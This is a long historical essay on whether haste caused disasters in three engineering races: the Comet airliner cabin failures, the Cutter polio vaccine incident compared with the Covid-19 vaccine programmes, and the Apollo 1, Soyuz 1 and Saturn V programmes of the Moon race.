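Cracks grow when tension pulls them open. Pressurizing a cabin once to double its working pressure reduces the tension at its window corners when it is pressurized again, so those corners last much longer than fresh ones. The Comets that carried passengers had never been pressurized to that level, and the stress at their window corners reached 43,000 pounds per square inch on every flight.

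The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case study by the American aviation regulator, calls this effect cold-working and attributes the section's long life largely to it. The assessors were more cautious, writing that it was at least a partial explanation but that there could be no direct proof. They had also noticed other differences between the section and a real cabin. The engineers had closed the section's open end with a stiff bulkhead, which stood near the important windows and might have altered the stress around them. The section also had fewer windows.

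De Havilland's chief structural engineer, Robert Harper, told the inquiry he knew that overpressure might lengthen the section's life. He had thought the margin was large enough to allow for this effect.

### Two crashes and a return to service

In May 1953 a Comet broke up in a violent storm near Calcutta, killing 43 people, and the storm remains the official cause. On 10 January 1954 another Comet left Rome for London. It was climbing through about 27,000 feet when a radio message from the crew stopped in mid-sentence, and it fell into the sea off Elba with 35 people on board. The aircraft had made 1,290 pressurised flights.

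BOAC immediately suspended its Comet passenger flights. A committee from the airline, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board listed the possible causes, including fire, loss of control and fatigue in the wing, where cracks had recently appeared on a test aircraft. The committee thought fatigue in the cabin was much less likely because a cabin's load changes far less often than a wing's. De Havilland's designers thought the 18,000 cycles had ruled it out. The committee decided that fire was the most likely cause, but had the aircraft modified against every danger it had considered. The changes included steel plate around the engines in case a turbine blade broke off, though there was no record of that happening.

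The Air Safety Board, which advised the minister, admitted that nobody had found a satisfactory cause. It still recommended flying again because it believed engineers had done everything humanly possible. It also wasn't normal practice to ground a whole type of aircraft after a single unexplained crash. The reasoning was otherwise thorough, but everyone took the result of the cabin test as settled.

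Flights resumed on 23 March, while the Navy was still raising wreckage. On 8 April a Comet flying from Rome to Cairo broke up near Naples, killing 21 people. The aircraft had made only 900 flights. Less than eight weeks earlier, its cabin had passed a test at 1.33 times working pressure. Such a test shows that a cabin is strong enough when tested, but gives little indication of how many more flights it will survive.

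### The tank at Farnborough

The government withdrew the Comet's certificate and asked the Royal Aircraft Establishment, its research centre at Farnborough, to find the cause. The director, Arnold Hall, decided on 18 April to test a whole cabin under repeated pressure. His staff put a used BOAC Comet into a tank holding 200,000 gallons of water and pumped more water into the cabin. They used water because it barely compresses, whereas a cabin full of compressed air would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. They also flexed the wings to imitate gusts, and after every thousand or so simulated flights they raised the pressure to 1.33 times normal.

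This Comet had made 1,230 flights in service. In late June, after another 1,830 simulated flights in the tank, its skin tore open from the corner of an escape-hatch window. Percy Walker, who ran the structures department, thought the total of 3,060 might equal about 2,500 real flights, since the tank didn't reproduce engine vibration and some other strains.

| Cabin | Highest earlier pressure, as a multiple of working pressure | Cycles or flights before it failed |
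|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section, 1953 | 2 | About 18,000 |
| Comet in the Farnborough tank | 1.33 | 3,060 |
| Comet lost off Elba | 1.33 | 1,290 |
| Comet lost near Naples | 1.33 | 900 (cause not proved) |

The tank result left doubt, because the tank aircraft had lasted more than twice as long as either of the lost ones. The Press Association's *Comet Inquiry*, a news report from November 1954, describes the Air Registration Board's lawyer pressing Walker about this. Walter Tye, the Board's chief technical officer, thought it improbable that two cabins would fail so early if 3,000 flights was a fair average. Walker was not surprised, because the longest of the three lives was little more than three times the shortest, and experience suggested a ratio of at least nine.

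The wreckage provided better evidence. Hall's staff had dropped wooden models from a balloon to see how a broken Comet would fall, and worked out that parts of the cabin had probably come down further back along the flight path. In August an Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the roof there, with signs of fatigue at the edge of a bolt hole beside the corner of an opening.

### The square windows

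*Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, an article by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, reports that the Elba aircraft failed at an opening in the roof that housed a radio aerial, and that the tank aircraft failed at the escape hatch. Nobody recovered enough of the Naples aircraft to tell where it failed. The article corrects the common claim that the Comet crashed because its windows were square.

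Lord Cohen, the judge who led the inquiry, mainly blamed high stress around all the openings, which left too little allowance for a bolt hole or a small flaw. The shape of the windows also mattered, because tight corners concentrate stress, and later Comets had oval windows. Hall told Cohen that the Comet needed only a thicker skin and some strengthening, according to a newspaper report of the time, *“Slight” Changes Needed*.

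### Would more time have helped?

Cohen found no negligence by anyone. De Havilland had estimated the stress near the window corners at 28,000 pounds per square inch, but this was an average over two or three inches of skin, and the company relied on tests to account for higher stresses within that area. Cohen accepted this as good practice for its day, though he wanted designers to use calculation and strain gauges, which measure how far metal stretches, more. He also blamed nobody for letting the Comets fly again in March. These findings are about fault and don't rule out that the company was going too fast.

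There is little direct evidence that competition cut the Comet's testing short. The FAA mentions that de Havilland was competing to be first, but Cohen described no test that managers had skipped to meet a deadline. Investigators of the Boeing 737 MAX later found much more evidence of that kind. Competition probably affected the Comet's design more than its testing, since a company less eager to get ahead might have accepted a heavier cabin or a lower cruising altitude.

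Engineers had studied fatigue for about a century. Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* reported that the government's barrister opened the inquiry by citing Nevil Shute's novel *No Highway*, whose hero predicts that fatigue will make an airliner crash. Designers had come to accept between 1949 and 1951 that wings wear out, but doubts about cabins reached de Havilland only around the time the Comet entered service. If the programme had run two years later, the company could have done the fatigue test before the first passenger flight, but it would probably have used the same test section and believed the same wrong result.

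A slower programme might have allowed the Comet to be designed to a stricter standard. The Board's proposals of June 1953 suggested that window frames might have to withstand three times the working pressure, and a Comet designed to that standard might have been strong enough even if nobody had discovered the error in the test. Delay would therefore probably have made the crashes less likely. Testing a complete, unused cabin would have reduced the risk more, though it would have used up one airframe.

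### Who gained from the lesson

The Board soon announced that it would require two airframes of certain new types for testing, one for strength and one for fatigue. From July 1956, British rules required a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not been through strength tests. The first Comets never returned to airline service because the changes they needed were too extensive and costly, as the minister explained to the Commons (Hansard, 1955).

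De Havilland published its findings and discussed them with firms abroad, so its rivals could learn from the Comet accidents without having similar ones themselves. Boeing's prototype flew only weeks after the cabin burst in the tank, too soon for the findings to have influenced it much, but Boeing's production airliner did not enter service until 1958, and Douglas's until 1959. The 707 had a "fail-safe" structure, though Boeing might have chosen one even without the Comet findings. In such a structure, neighbouring parts can take over the load if one cracks, and barriers keep cracks from spreading. De Havilland had relied on a "safe life" for the Comet, which meant retiring or repairing parts before the age at which it expected trouble. That approach works only if the expected age is right.

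Fatigue remained a problem after the lessons of the Comet. *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016) discusses the 1958 crashes of Boeing's B-47 bombers alongside those of the Comet.

Air travel recovered from the failure, but de Havilland never regained its lead. The redesigned Comet 4 flew the first transatlantic jet service on 4 October 1958, and the company built 77 of this model and its variants, about twice as many as all other Comets combined. The larger Boeing 707 began crossing the Atlantic 22 days later. The 707 and the Douglas DC-8 each outsold the Comet many times over.

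## Polio vaccine in 1955 and Covid-19 vaccines in 2020

The United States government licensed the first polio vaccine on 12 April 1955, the same day that scientists announced it had worked in a very large trial. Two weeks later, doctors were reporting paralysis in children who had received vaccine from one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories. As with the Comet, the people in charge had trusted a test result that did not apply to the product on sale. In December 2020 the US government authorised two Covid-19 vaccines, less than a year after researchers had published the genetic sequence of the virus, and both worked well in general use.

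### A careful trial and a hasty licence

Polio is a viral infection that usually passes unnoticed but sometimes reaches the nerves and paralyses the patient. Jonas Salk, at the University of Pittsburgh, grew the virus in monkey kidney cells and killed it with formaldehyde, which left it still able to train the immune system. A charity, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, backed the work. According to *Lessons from the Salk Polio Vaccine* (Juskewitch, Tapia and Windebank, 2010), six years passed between the key laboratory discoveries and the end of a trial involving 1.8 million children.

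That trial, in 1954, was cautious. The government's Laboratory of Biologics Control found live virus in two of the first six lots it tested, and the makers' own tests found it in two more, according to the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955). The Foundation's advisers postponed the trial for four weeks, until ten more batches had tested clean. The maker's, Salk's and the government's laboratories all had to test the vaccine before any child received it. The Foundation also used only the two largest producers, Parke Davis and Eli Lilly, to reduce variation, even though Cutter had made lots that passed the tests.

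In August 1954, long before anyone knew the result, the Foundation ordered up to 27 million doses of vaccine to keep the makers in production. From January 1955 the makers sent records and samples to the government laboratory, which began checking them early so that children could have the vaccine by summer, when polio was at its worst.

Thomas Francis of the University of Michigan announced the trial's result on 12 April. Consultants met and unanimously recommended a licence the same day, and the government licensed six firms that day too. The laboratory released 13 lots that day and the next, four of them Cutter's. It had finished monkey tests on only six lots and cell-culture tests on about half of those it released, and for most lots it relied on the makers' paperwork. Makers had to send records only for the lots they wanted to sell, so the laboratory did not see how many they had thrown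 away after finding live virus.

The instructions had also become looser. Salk wrote a 55-page protocol for the trial, but the recipe for the commercial vaccine was five pages long, according to Gavi's *The Cutter Incident by Paul Offit*, a review of the vaccine scientist's 2005 book. Offit found that all five firms supplying the public had trouble killing the virus as steadily as Salk expected.

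### A straight line to zero

Salk's confidence came from a formula that chemists use for many simple reactions:

N(t) = N0·e^(−kt)

Here N0 is the amount of live virus at the start, t is the time the virus has spent in formaldehyde, and k measures how fast it dies. The formula holds if every virus particle has the same chance of dying in any given hour. It gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Salk could follow this line for two or three days, after which so little live virus remained that his small samples usually contained none. He extended the line to work out how much longer the vaccine needed in formaldehyde.

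The government statisticians Cornfield, Halperin and Moore worked through an example in *Some Statistical Aspects of Safety Testing the Salk Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1956). A batch starts with two million infectious doses per cubic centimetre, where one dose is enough to infect half of the cell cultures that receive it. The amount falls about 250-fold a day, which makes k about 5.5. After two and a half days, two infectious doses are left per cubic centimetre. After six days, the line predicts one in every 125 million cubic centimetres, a volume more than four times the Foundation's whole order. The predicted amount never reaches zero, but it gets close enough to explain why Salk and his colleagues wrote of a margin that "guarantees absolute safety".

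However, particles inside a clump of virus, or stuck in a scrap of monkey tissue, do not have the same chance of dying as the rest, because the formaldehyde may not reach them. Later accounts of the Cutter vaccine often blame clumps, while the statisticians' model has tissue doing the shielding, but the effect on the line is the same. They supposed that the batch also contained one shielded infectious dose in every 50 cubic centimetres, or 0.02 per cubic centimetre:

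| Days in formaldehyde | Live virus if the line holds (infectious doses per cubic centimetre) | Live virus with a little of it shielded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 2.02 |
| 6 | 0.000000008 | 0.02 |

Nobody could distinguish 2 from 2.02 with the methods available at the time. By the sixth day, the second batch is more than two million times as infectious as the first, and waiting longer does not help.

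One maker had produced 104 batches of single virus types for five successive lots, and 12 of the batches still contained live virus when the formaldehyde should have killed it all. Cornfield and colleagues fitted curves to those 12 and to 17 that had passed. In 26 of the 29, the virus died more and more slowly than the straight line predicted. But the curves of the failed batches looked no different from the others, so a maker studying them could have learned that the line was unreliable but not which batches were dangerous.

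### What a small test can miss

If the line could not guarantee safety, the makers had to test for leftover live virus. Suppose a vaccine contains an average of m infectious particles per dose, scattered at random, and a laboratory tests v doses with a method that detects every particle. The chance that the laboratory finds none is e^(−mv).

If a batch has one infectious dose per thousand and the laboratory tests 30 doses, the expected number of infectious doses in the test, mv, is 0.03. The test would miss the live virus about 97 per cent of the time (e^(−0.03) ≈ 0.97). To have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it, the laboratory would have to test about 3,000 doses. If 400,000 children received this vaccine, about 400 of them would get live virus.

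Even this assumes a perfect method. One critic, M. V. Veldee, suggested that formaldehyde might harden the material around a virus particle so that it could not infect cells in a dish, but that enzymes in a child's body might later release it. Cornfield and his colleagues knew of no evidence for or against this.

Some tests may have found the virus before the vaccine went on sale. Bernice Eddy, a scientist at the government laboratory, injected monkeys with samples of Cutter's vaccine and found that three of six samples paralysed them. She told her superior, William Workman, according to Infinite Women's *Bernice Eddy*, an online biography that dates this to August 1954. The Public Health Service's published calendar of events does not mention her warning and records only negative results for the six production lots that the laboratory fully tested. The two accounts could both be true if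 Eddy tested different lots. If Eddy's account is right, the laboratory already had the evidence it needed, and testing more monkeys would have helped only if someone had acted on the results.

### The people Cutter's vaccine paralysed

The government received the first report, of a paralysed child in Chicago, on 25 April, and reports of five more cases from California the next day. On 27 April the Surgeon General asked Cutter to recall its vaccine, and the firm alerted its distributors within an hour. Of the 55 vaccinated children with full records, 43 first lost movement in the injected limb, which is hard to explain by coincidence.

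Counts of the harm differ in what they include. *A Summary of Data On Cases of Poliomyelitis* (Nathanson and Hall, 1955) lists 204 cases by October: 79 in vaccinated people and 125 in people who had not had the vaccine (105 family members of vaccinated people and 20 others in their communities). The virus paralysed 158 of the 204 people and killed 11. Investigators could trace 168 cases to a production lot, and 138 of these came from two of Cutter's lots. They found no cases from another lot, which supplied about 34,000 injections.

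In *The Cutter Incident*, Nathanson and Langmuir (1963) attributed more than 250 cases to the vaccine. Other totals include mild illness or exposure alone. The online article *the cutter incident* gives 40,000 cases, 200 children with some paralysis and 10 deaths. The review *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives about 120,000 contaminated doses, at least 220,000 people exposed, 164 severely paralysed and 10 dead. The large and small figures are compatible because only a small fraction of people who catch polio become paralysed.

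Cutter was probably not the only manufacturer with a problem. The government counted 11 polio cases among schoolchildren who received Wyeth's vaccine, where it had expected two, and *The Wyeth Problem* (Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, 1955) examined the cases that followed certain Wyeth lots. Carelessness at one firm is therefore a poor explanation on its own. *The Cutter Incident* (Treanor, 2006), another review of Offit's book, likewise describes several causes, including a method of killing the virus that manufacturers did not fully understand.

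### Would a slower licence have helped?

There is little sign that the makers hurried to beat one another. The pressure came from the approaching summer polio season and from frightened parents. The Public Health Service itself blamed speed for some of the trouble, writing that the vaccine had moved from experiment to mass production with "unprecedented rapidity". Drugs that regulators approve just before a deadline raise a similar suspicion that speed caused problems, but in the polio case investigators later learned what more testing would have revealed.

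After the recall, laboratories tested 16 of the 17 lots of vaccine that Cutter had bottled. They tested nearly six litres in cell cultures and also used 391 ordinary monkeys and 178 made more sensitive with cortisone. All six lots that epidemiologists had linked to extra polio cases tested positive. A test on this scale before release would very probably have stopped those lots, but the laboratory had little reason to want one while it believed in Salk's line.

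A shorter delay might have been enough. On 5 and 6 May the six manufacturers met government advisers and described all their experience, including the lots they had never submitted because they had failed. The government learned only then how often live virus survived the treatment. The meeting did not depend on any new discovery and could have taken place in March.

Delaying the vaccine would also have left some children paralysed. In the 1954 trial areas, which had more polio than most, the disease paralysed about 50 in every 100,000 children aged five to nine that year, and the vaccine prevented at least half of such cases. On those figures, leaving five million children unprotected for a whole season would have led to roughly 1,250 extra cases of paralysis, several times the number that Cutter's vaccine caused. A delay of a few weeks in spring would have led to far fewer. The officials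 were right to want the vaccine by summer, but they had time to check it better.

The Surgeon General advised doctors to stop all polio vaccinations on 7 May, and within a week the government began clearing vaccine again, firm by firm. It soon required larger tests at two stages of production and made manufacturers report their failures more fully. It also made its guidelines binding and replaced the small laboratory with a better-staffed division, which put a scientist in each manufacturer's plant. By 1956 each lot had to pass tests on two samples of 500 cubic centimetres for each virus type, and on 1,500 cubic centimetres of the final mixture. A test of 1,500 doses would still miss contamination of one infectious dose per thousand about 22 per cent of the time, so officials also considered whether a plant's recent lots had been consistently clean.

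Vaccination as a whole recovered from the failure. From late May to the end of 1955, the government released 37.5 million cubic centimetres of vaccine with no further known cases of this kind. Within a year, 30 million American children had received the vaccine and polio cases had fallen by almost half, according to the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology. A court later ordered Cutter to pay compensation, although it did not find the firm negligent.

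### Which steps the Covid-19 programmes overlapped

*From COVID-19 research to vaccine application*, written in June 2020, reports that vaccines had taken more than ten years to develop on average. Much of that time is spent waiting, because a company usually finishes a small safety trial before planning a larger one, and it does not build a factory until it knows that the product works.

In 2020 companies started each stage before finishing the previous one. Moderna, an American firm, injected its first volunteer on 16 March, about nine weeks after the virus's genetic sequence became public. On 27 July both Moderna and Pfizer, with its German partner BioNTech, began the large trials that would determine whether their vaccines were safe and effective. Manufacturers were already making doses they would have to throw away if the trials failed, and regulators reviewed data as it arrived. The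 companies also had a head start, because scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses and knew which protein to target.

Both Covid-19 vaccines used messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. The recipient's cells make one protein of the virus, and the immune system learns to recognise it. Manufacturing them involves no live coronavirus, so Cutter's failure to kill all the virus in its vaccine could not happen again.

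The companies and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator, kept the large trial in which chance decides who gets the vaccine and who gets a placebo. In June the FDA said that a vaccine should prevent at least half of cases. In October it added that companies should follow half of their volunteers for at least two months after the last dose. President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election on 3 November, and the White House resisted the two-month rule because it made that nearly impossible. The FDA published the rule anyway. In September nine of the rival companies had already made a joint pledge not to rush a vaccine to market before it met clear standards, which ASBMB connects with the lesson of Cutter.

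About 43,500 people joined the Pfizer trial. Counting from a week after the second dose, 8 people in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group fell ill with Covid-19. The groups were almost the same size, so the vaccine's efficacy was about 1 − 8/162, or 95 per cent. In Moderna's trial of about 30,000 people, the numbers were 11 and 185, an efficacy of 94 per cent. All 30 severe cases in that trial were in the placebo group. Outside advisers discussed the Pfizer results at a public meeting on 10 December. The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine the next day, three weeks after the company applied, and Moderna's a week later.

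### What went wrong in the Covid race

Many Covid-19 vaccine candidates failed. The University of Queensland and its partner CSL gave up their vaccine in December 2020 because it caused false positive HIV tests in some volunteers. Merck, one of the most experienced vaccine makers in the world, dropped both of its candidates a month later after weak results. The German company CureVac reported in 2021 that its messenger RNA vaccine was only about 48 per cent effective, and later withdrew it. In a British trial of the vaccine from Oxford University and AstraZeneca, a disagreement over how to measure the vaccine's strength led researchers to give some volunteers half the intended first dose, which made the results hard to interpret.

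The worst manufacturing failure happened in Baltimore, where Emergent BioSolutions was making both the AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines. Its workers contaminated a batch of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine with material from AstraZeneca's. Quality checks caught the batch before anyone received it, and the company had to discard up to 15 million doses. Congressional investigators later put the plant's total loss at almost 400 million doses. Making two vaccines in one plant during an emergency increased the risk of a mix-up, but inspectors also found poor cleaning and training, which can occur without a deadline.

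Trials also missed some rare harms. The AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines, which use a harmless virus to carry genetic instructions, occasionally caused dangerous blood clots. By spring 2022 American officials had confirmed 60 such cases after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, or about one for every 300,000 doses, and nine were fatal. By the formula used for the 30-dose test, a trial with 20,000 vaccinated volunteers has about a 94 per cent chance of having no cases at that rate. Johnson & Johnson's trial had one, which was not enough to establish a link. Doctors' reports revealed the danger once millions had received the vaccine, and in April 2021 the United States suspended its use for ten days after six cases. The messenger RNA vaccines caused rare heart inflammation, mostly in young men, which the trials had also been too small to show.

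Vladimir Putin announced the approval of Russia's Sputnik V vaccine on 11 August 2020, after tests on 76 volunteers. The large trial began only the following month. The vaccine was named after the first satellite, which suggests how much the Russian government cared about being first. In February 2021 its developers reported 16 cases among some 15,000 vaccinated people and 62 among about 4,900 who had a placebo, an efficacy of about 92 per cent. Outside scientists complained of inconsistencies in the data. Even if the figure is right, it does not justify approving the vaccine in August, when nobody could have known it.

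### What made the difference

Operation Warp Speed, the United States' Covid-19 vaccine programme, supported companies working with three different technologies, much as the managers of the atomic bomb project had pursued several routes to a bomb. When one company's vaccine failed, officials still had other candidates, so they did not have to choose between a doubtful vaccine and none. In 1955 six firms held licences to make polio vaccine, but they all made the same one and relied on the same assumption about formaldehyde, so the number of firms gave little protection against a mistake in the method.

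Money let the companies prepare for their vaccines to succeed without having to count on it. The American government paid Moderna for research and ordered doses in advance. Pfizer turned down government money for development but had a large order that depended on authorisation. But the Foundation had done something similar with its 1954 order, and Emergent also had a generous government contract. Guaranteed money makes it easier for a firm to accept a slow trial or throw away a bad batch, but somebody still has to insist on both.

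The size of the trial alone cannot explain the difference either, since Salk's trial was far larger than Pfizer's. Salk's trial gave good evidence about the vaccine that children received in 1954. Time magazine pointed out that the 1955 vaccine was different, notably in how the makers tested it. Cutter's vaccine had not been in the trial, so the trial was not a representative test of it. In 2020 regulators required companies to show that vaccine from their commercial factories matched what the volunteers had received. This rule probably mattered as much as the trials.

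The developers of 2020 were also lucky that their target was easier than it might have been. Teams using quite different methods produced vaccines that worked, including the Russian one, which suggests that the coronavirus was fairly easy to vaccinate against. By contrast, researchers have been trying to make an HIV vaccine since the 1980s, with large trials and plenty of money, and still do not have one.

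## The Moon race, 1967 to 1972: Apollo 1, Soyuz 1, Saturn V and N1

The space race began in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik. In April 1961 a Soviet cosmonaut, Yuri Gagarin, became the first person in space, and six weeks later President Kennedy proposed landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. In August 1964 the Soviet leadership secretly committed to getting there first. Early in 1967 each country lost the first crew of a new spacecraft, and each was building a rocket more than 100 metres tall. The American Saturn V carried astronauts to the first Moon landing in July 1969, while the Soviet N1 failed on all four of its launches. Both countries were in the same race, so the race alone cannot explain why their results differed so much.

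### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967 Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee climbed into an Apollo spacecraft on its launch pad in Florida to rehearse the countdown for a flight the next month. At 6.31 pm the crew reported a fire. About 15 seconds later the pressure burst the cabin, and about ten seconds after that the air inside was lethal. The launch pad staff took about five minutes to open the hatches.

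The cabin contained pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, slightly above the pressure of the air outside. In orbit the pure oxygen would have been at only 5 pounds per square inch. The cabin therefore held more than three times as much oxygen as it would have in space, and over five times as much as the same volume of ordinary air. Things that barely smoulder in air burn fiercely in such an atmosphere.

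NASA's *Report of the Apollo 204 Review Board*, which uses the mission's original number, concludes that an electric arc near the floor on Grissom's side probably started the fire. The Board never proved this, because the fire had destroyed the wiring there. It listed six conditions that had led to the disaster:

1. a sealed cabin full of pressurised oxygen
2. combustible material spread throughout the cabin
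3. vulnerable electrical wiring
4. vulnerable pipes carrying a coolant that could burn and corrode
5. poor means of escape for the crew
6. poor arrangements for rescue and medical help

The hatch opened inwards, so even slightly higher pressure inside held it shut, and removing it took at least 90 seconds even in good conditions. NASA had considered a quick-opening hatch but rejected it, fearing it might open by accident in space. Grissom had nearly drowned in 1961 when the hatch of his Mercury capsule blew open after splashdown.

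Nobody had classified the countdown rehearsal as hazardous. NASA routinely applied that label to tests with fuelled rockets, explosives, high-pressure tanks or altitude chambers, and this rocket had no fuel. The crew had asked to practise an emergency exit at the end, because the next rehearsal would use a fuelled rocket and therefore counted as dangerous.

Engineers had tested for fire, but under the wrong conditions. They chose Teflon to insulate the wires after melting a wire inside a bundle without starting a lasting fire. Those tests used oxygen at 5 pounds per square inch, the pressure in orbit. After the accident, tests at 16.5 pounds showed that sparks from an arc could ignite material several inches away. The investigators also built a full-size copy of the cabin, filled it with the same materials and set it alight, and the fire developed much as the real one had. The Board remarked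 that laboratory tests on small samples could mislead, as de Havilland had learned from testing a short section of Comet cabin.

Earlier successes had hidden the danger. Before the fire, technicians had pressurised the same spacecraft with pure oxygen above atmospheric pressure four times, for six and a quarter hours in all, without incident. The earlier Mercury and Gemini spacecraft had also used pure oxygen. According to the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), this record led to "overconfidence and complacency", even though NASA had paid for research on oxygen fires and knew of serious ones elsewhere. Officials' only explanation was that they believed they had removed every source of ignition. Frank Borman, an astronaut on the Review Board, said that none of the astronauts had seriously considered a fire in the spacecraft, according to Apollo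 Explorer's *Moonport*, a history of the launch site.

#### Haste and the fire

There is evidence that work on the spacecraft was rushed. Its maker, North American Aviation, delivered it with 113 significant engineering changes still to make, and engineers ordered another 623 afterwards. Nobody had tested a complete spacecraft for vibration damage. Investigators found a wrench socket that a worker had left inside. The evening before the test, staff received 209 pages of revised instructions, though the Board judged that these did not contribute to the accident.

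More than a year before the fire, a NASA team under General Samuel Phillips had severely criticised North American's management. NASA told senators that the problems Phillips had found were unrelated to the fire. Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy were not sure, because the Apollo 1 spacecraft had been on the production line when Phillips inspected the company.

NASA's head, James Webb, provided the most direct link to the schedule. He testified in November 1967 that some of the changes in the redesigned spacecraft used knowledge that was available at the time of the fire, but that NASA could not have applied it without a major change to the whole schedule. He mentioned the removal of combustible material among the improvements but did not make clear whether it was one of the changes the schedule had prevented.

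Without a deadline, NASA would probably still have chosen pure oxygen. A system that mixed oxygen with nitrogen would have been heavier and more complicated, and breathing nitrogen could have given astronauts the bends if the pressure dropped suddenly. Years of success with pure oxygen would have reassured an unhurried team just as much. More time might have produced better wiring and fewer combustible materials, and either could have prevented the deaths. But managers who saw no danger in the test would have had little reason to spend the extra time on fire safety.

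The fire counts here as a failure during a test, not on a first attempt. It was recoverable, and investigators had the wreck and other advantages they would have lacked if the cabin had burned in orbit. NASA replaced most of the flammable materials, fitted a hatch that opened outwards in seconds and changed the cabin atmosphere on the launch pad to a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen. The first crewed Apollo flight, Apollo 7, flew in October 1968, about 20 months late, and went well.

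### Soyuz 1

Six weeks after the fire, General Nikolai Kamanin, who ran cosmonaut training, told Warsaw Radio that unnecessary haste had killed the Americans and that the Soviet Union was in no such hurry. The Soviet Union was then about to launch the first crewed flight of Soyuz, a new spacecraft that had not yet made a successful uncrewed flight.

The Space Review's *Fifty years later*, a history based largely on Russian documents, describes three attempts to fly Soyuz. In November 1966, the first spacecraft could not point itself correctly for its return and was destroyed. In December, a failed launch ended in an explosion that wrecked the launch pad. The third spacecraft, in February 1967, came back with a hole in its heat shield and sank in a lake.

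The obvious next step was another flight without a crew, but Soviet leaders wanted something spectacular. No cosmonaut had flown for two years, while American astronauts had completed ten Gemini missions and practised docking in orbit. May Day was approaching, and the fiftieth anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution fell that autumn. The plan was to launch Vladimir Komarov alone in Soyuz 1 and three more men in Soyuz 2 the next day. The two craft would dock, and two of the Soyuz 2 crew would crawl along the outside to join Komarov.

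Vasily Mishin, who led the design bureau, asked the specialists whether their systems were ready. Most recommended flying with a crew. Ivan Prudnikov, a department head, objected that the strengthened heat shield needed more testing, and at least two other senior men objected at various stages, but the majority overruled them. In mid-April engineers reported at least 101 faults in the two spacecraft. Kamanin had told a government commission in March that he had full confidence in the flight. He now wrote in his diary that he did not, but that he had no strong enough reason to oppose it. At the meeting on 20 April every official confirmed that his system was ready, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Final decision to launch Soyuz-1*.

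Komarov took off on 23 April. One of his two solar panels failed to open, which left the craft unbalanced and short of power, and an orientation sensor had fogged up. Mission control cancelled Soyuz 2. After an automatic attempt to return failed, Komarov had to use a procedure he had never trained for. On the daylight side of the Earth, he lined up the spacecraft by hand, using the horizon as a guide. Gyroscopes then held it steady through the darkness, and he took over again when it returned to daylight. He fired the engine correctly, and the capsule came down through the atmosphere.

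Then the parachutes failed. A small parachute opened but could not pull the main one out of its container. The reserve parachute came out beneath the small one, which was still attached, and tangled with it. The capsule hit the ground at about 40 metres a second, killing Komarov, and caught fire.

The official inquiry concluded that air pressure in the cabin had squeezed the walls of the parachute container inwards and jammed the main parachute. As The Space Review explains, none of the three earlier flights could have revealed this. The first craft never got as far as opening its parachute, the second never left the ground, and the hole in the third let the pressure equalise. Four capsules dropped from aircraft had landed safely, but the investigators attributed this to chance. Engineers also circulated another explanation, that workers had baked the capsule's heat protection without covering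 the parachute containers, which left the inside walls rough and sticky. Some of the factory's workers denied this.

On either account, Soyuz 2 probably had the same defect. If the solar panel had opened properly and the mission had gone ahead, all four cosmonauts would probably have died.

Soyuz 1 is therefore stronger evidence against racing than the Apollo fire. Even the people who opposed the launch had not considered that the parachute might fail, so more discussion might not have helped. But another uncrewed flight that returned with its heat shield intact would have tested the parachute under the conditions that made it fail. The leadership skipped that flight largely to catch up with the Americans and celebrate the anniversaries. In a 1990 interview, Mishin denied that pressure from above had led his deputies into errors, but he also complained about officials who were always shouting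 at them to hurry.

After the accident, the designers changed the parachute container and flew several more Soyuz craft without crews. Cosmonauts carried out the docking and transfer in January 1969, and later versions of Soyuz have been in use ever since.

#### Unreliable stories about Komarov

Historians have found no good evidence for some scenes in popular accounts of the flight. In one, Komarov screams with rage at the engineers and politicians as he falls, while American listening posts in Turkey record him. In others, the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, weeps during a video call, and Komarov's wife says goodbye to him from the ground.

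In the recordings of his conversations with mission control, Komarov calmly discusses engine pressures. The Space Review quotes him telling the controllers not to worry, minutes before he lost contact. Nobody could have heard him during the last part of the fall, because the antenna he needed was in the lines of the main parachute, which never came out. According to Smithsonian magazine, no credible source has ever produced the supposed recording.

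The story that Gagarin tried to stop the launch through a memo to a KGB officer also needs caution. It comes from the book *Starman*, and *New Account of a Russian Cosmonaut's Death Rife with Errors* reports that historians consider its account of the flight grossly inaccurate. The book's authors replied in SpaceNews that officials often write memos to protect themselves, so historians should give some weight to what witnesses say privately. That is a reasonable general rule, but it doesn't make this memo more likely to have existed. The documented objections are enough to show that people had doubts.

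### Saturn V

Saturn V had three stages, each of which dropped away when its fuel ran out. The first stage had five F-1 engines, each with a thrust of about 690 tons. No engine that size had flown before, and in June 1962 an F-1 broke apart on a test stand in California.

The cause was combustion instability. Fuel and oxygen entered the chamber through thousands of small holes in a metal plate and burned just below it. If the flame flickered, it sent out a pressure wave, which bounced off the walls, disturbed the flame again and could grow strong enough to destroy the engine within a fraction of a second. Nobody had a theory good enough to predict which plate design would prevent this.

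The engineers worked largely by trial and error on a test stand, where repeated failures were expensive but killed nobody. They set off small bombs inside running engines to start the instability, then measured how long the flame took to settle. After about 2,000 full-scale firings, they had a plate divided by metal baffles that let the engine recover from the bomb within about a tenth of a second.

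The Saturn V's engines could run many times, so the makers fired each one before installing it. NASA then clamped every completed first stage to a stand and fired all five engines together. It also test-fired every second and third stage on smaller stands. In January 1967, a week before the Apollo fire, a third stage exploded during one of these tests in Sacramento because a supplier had welded a gas tank with the wrong material.

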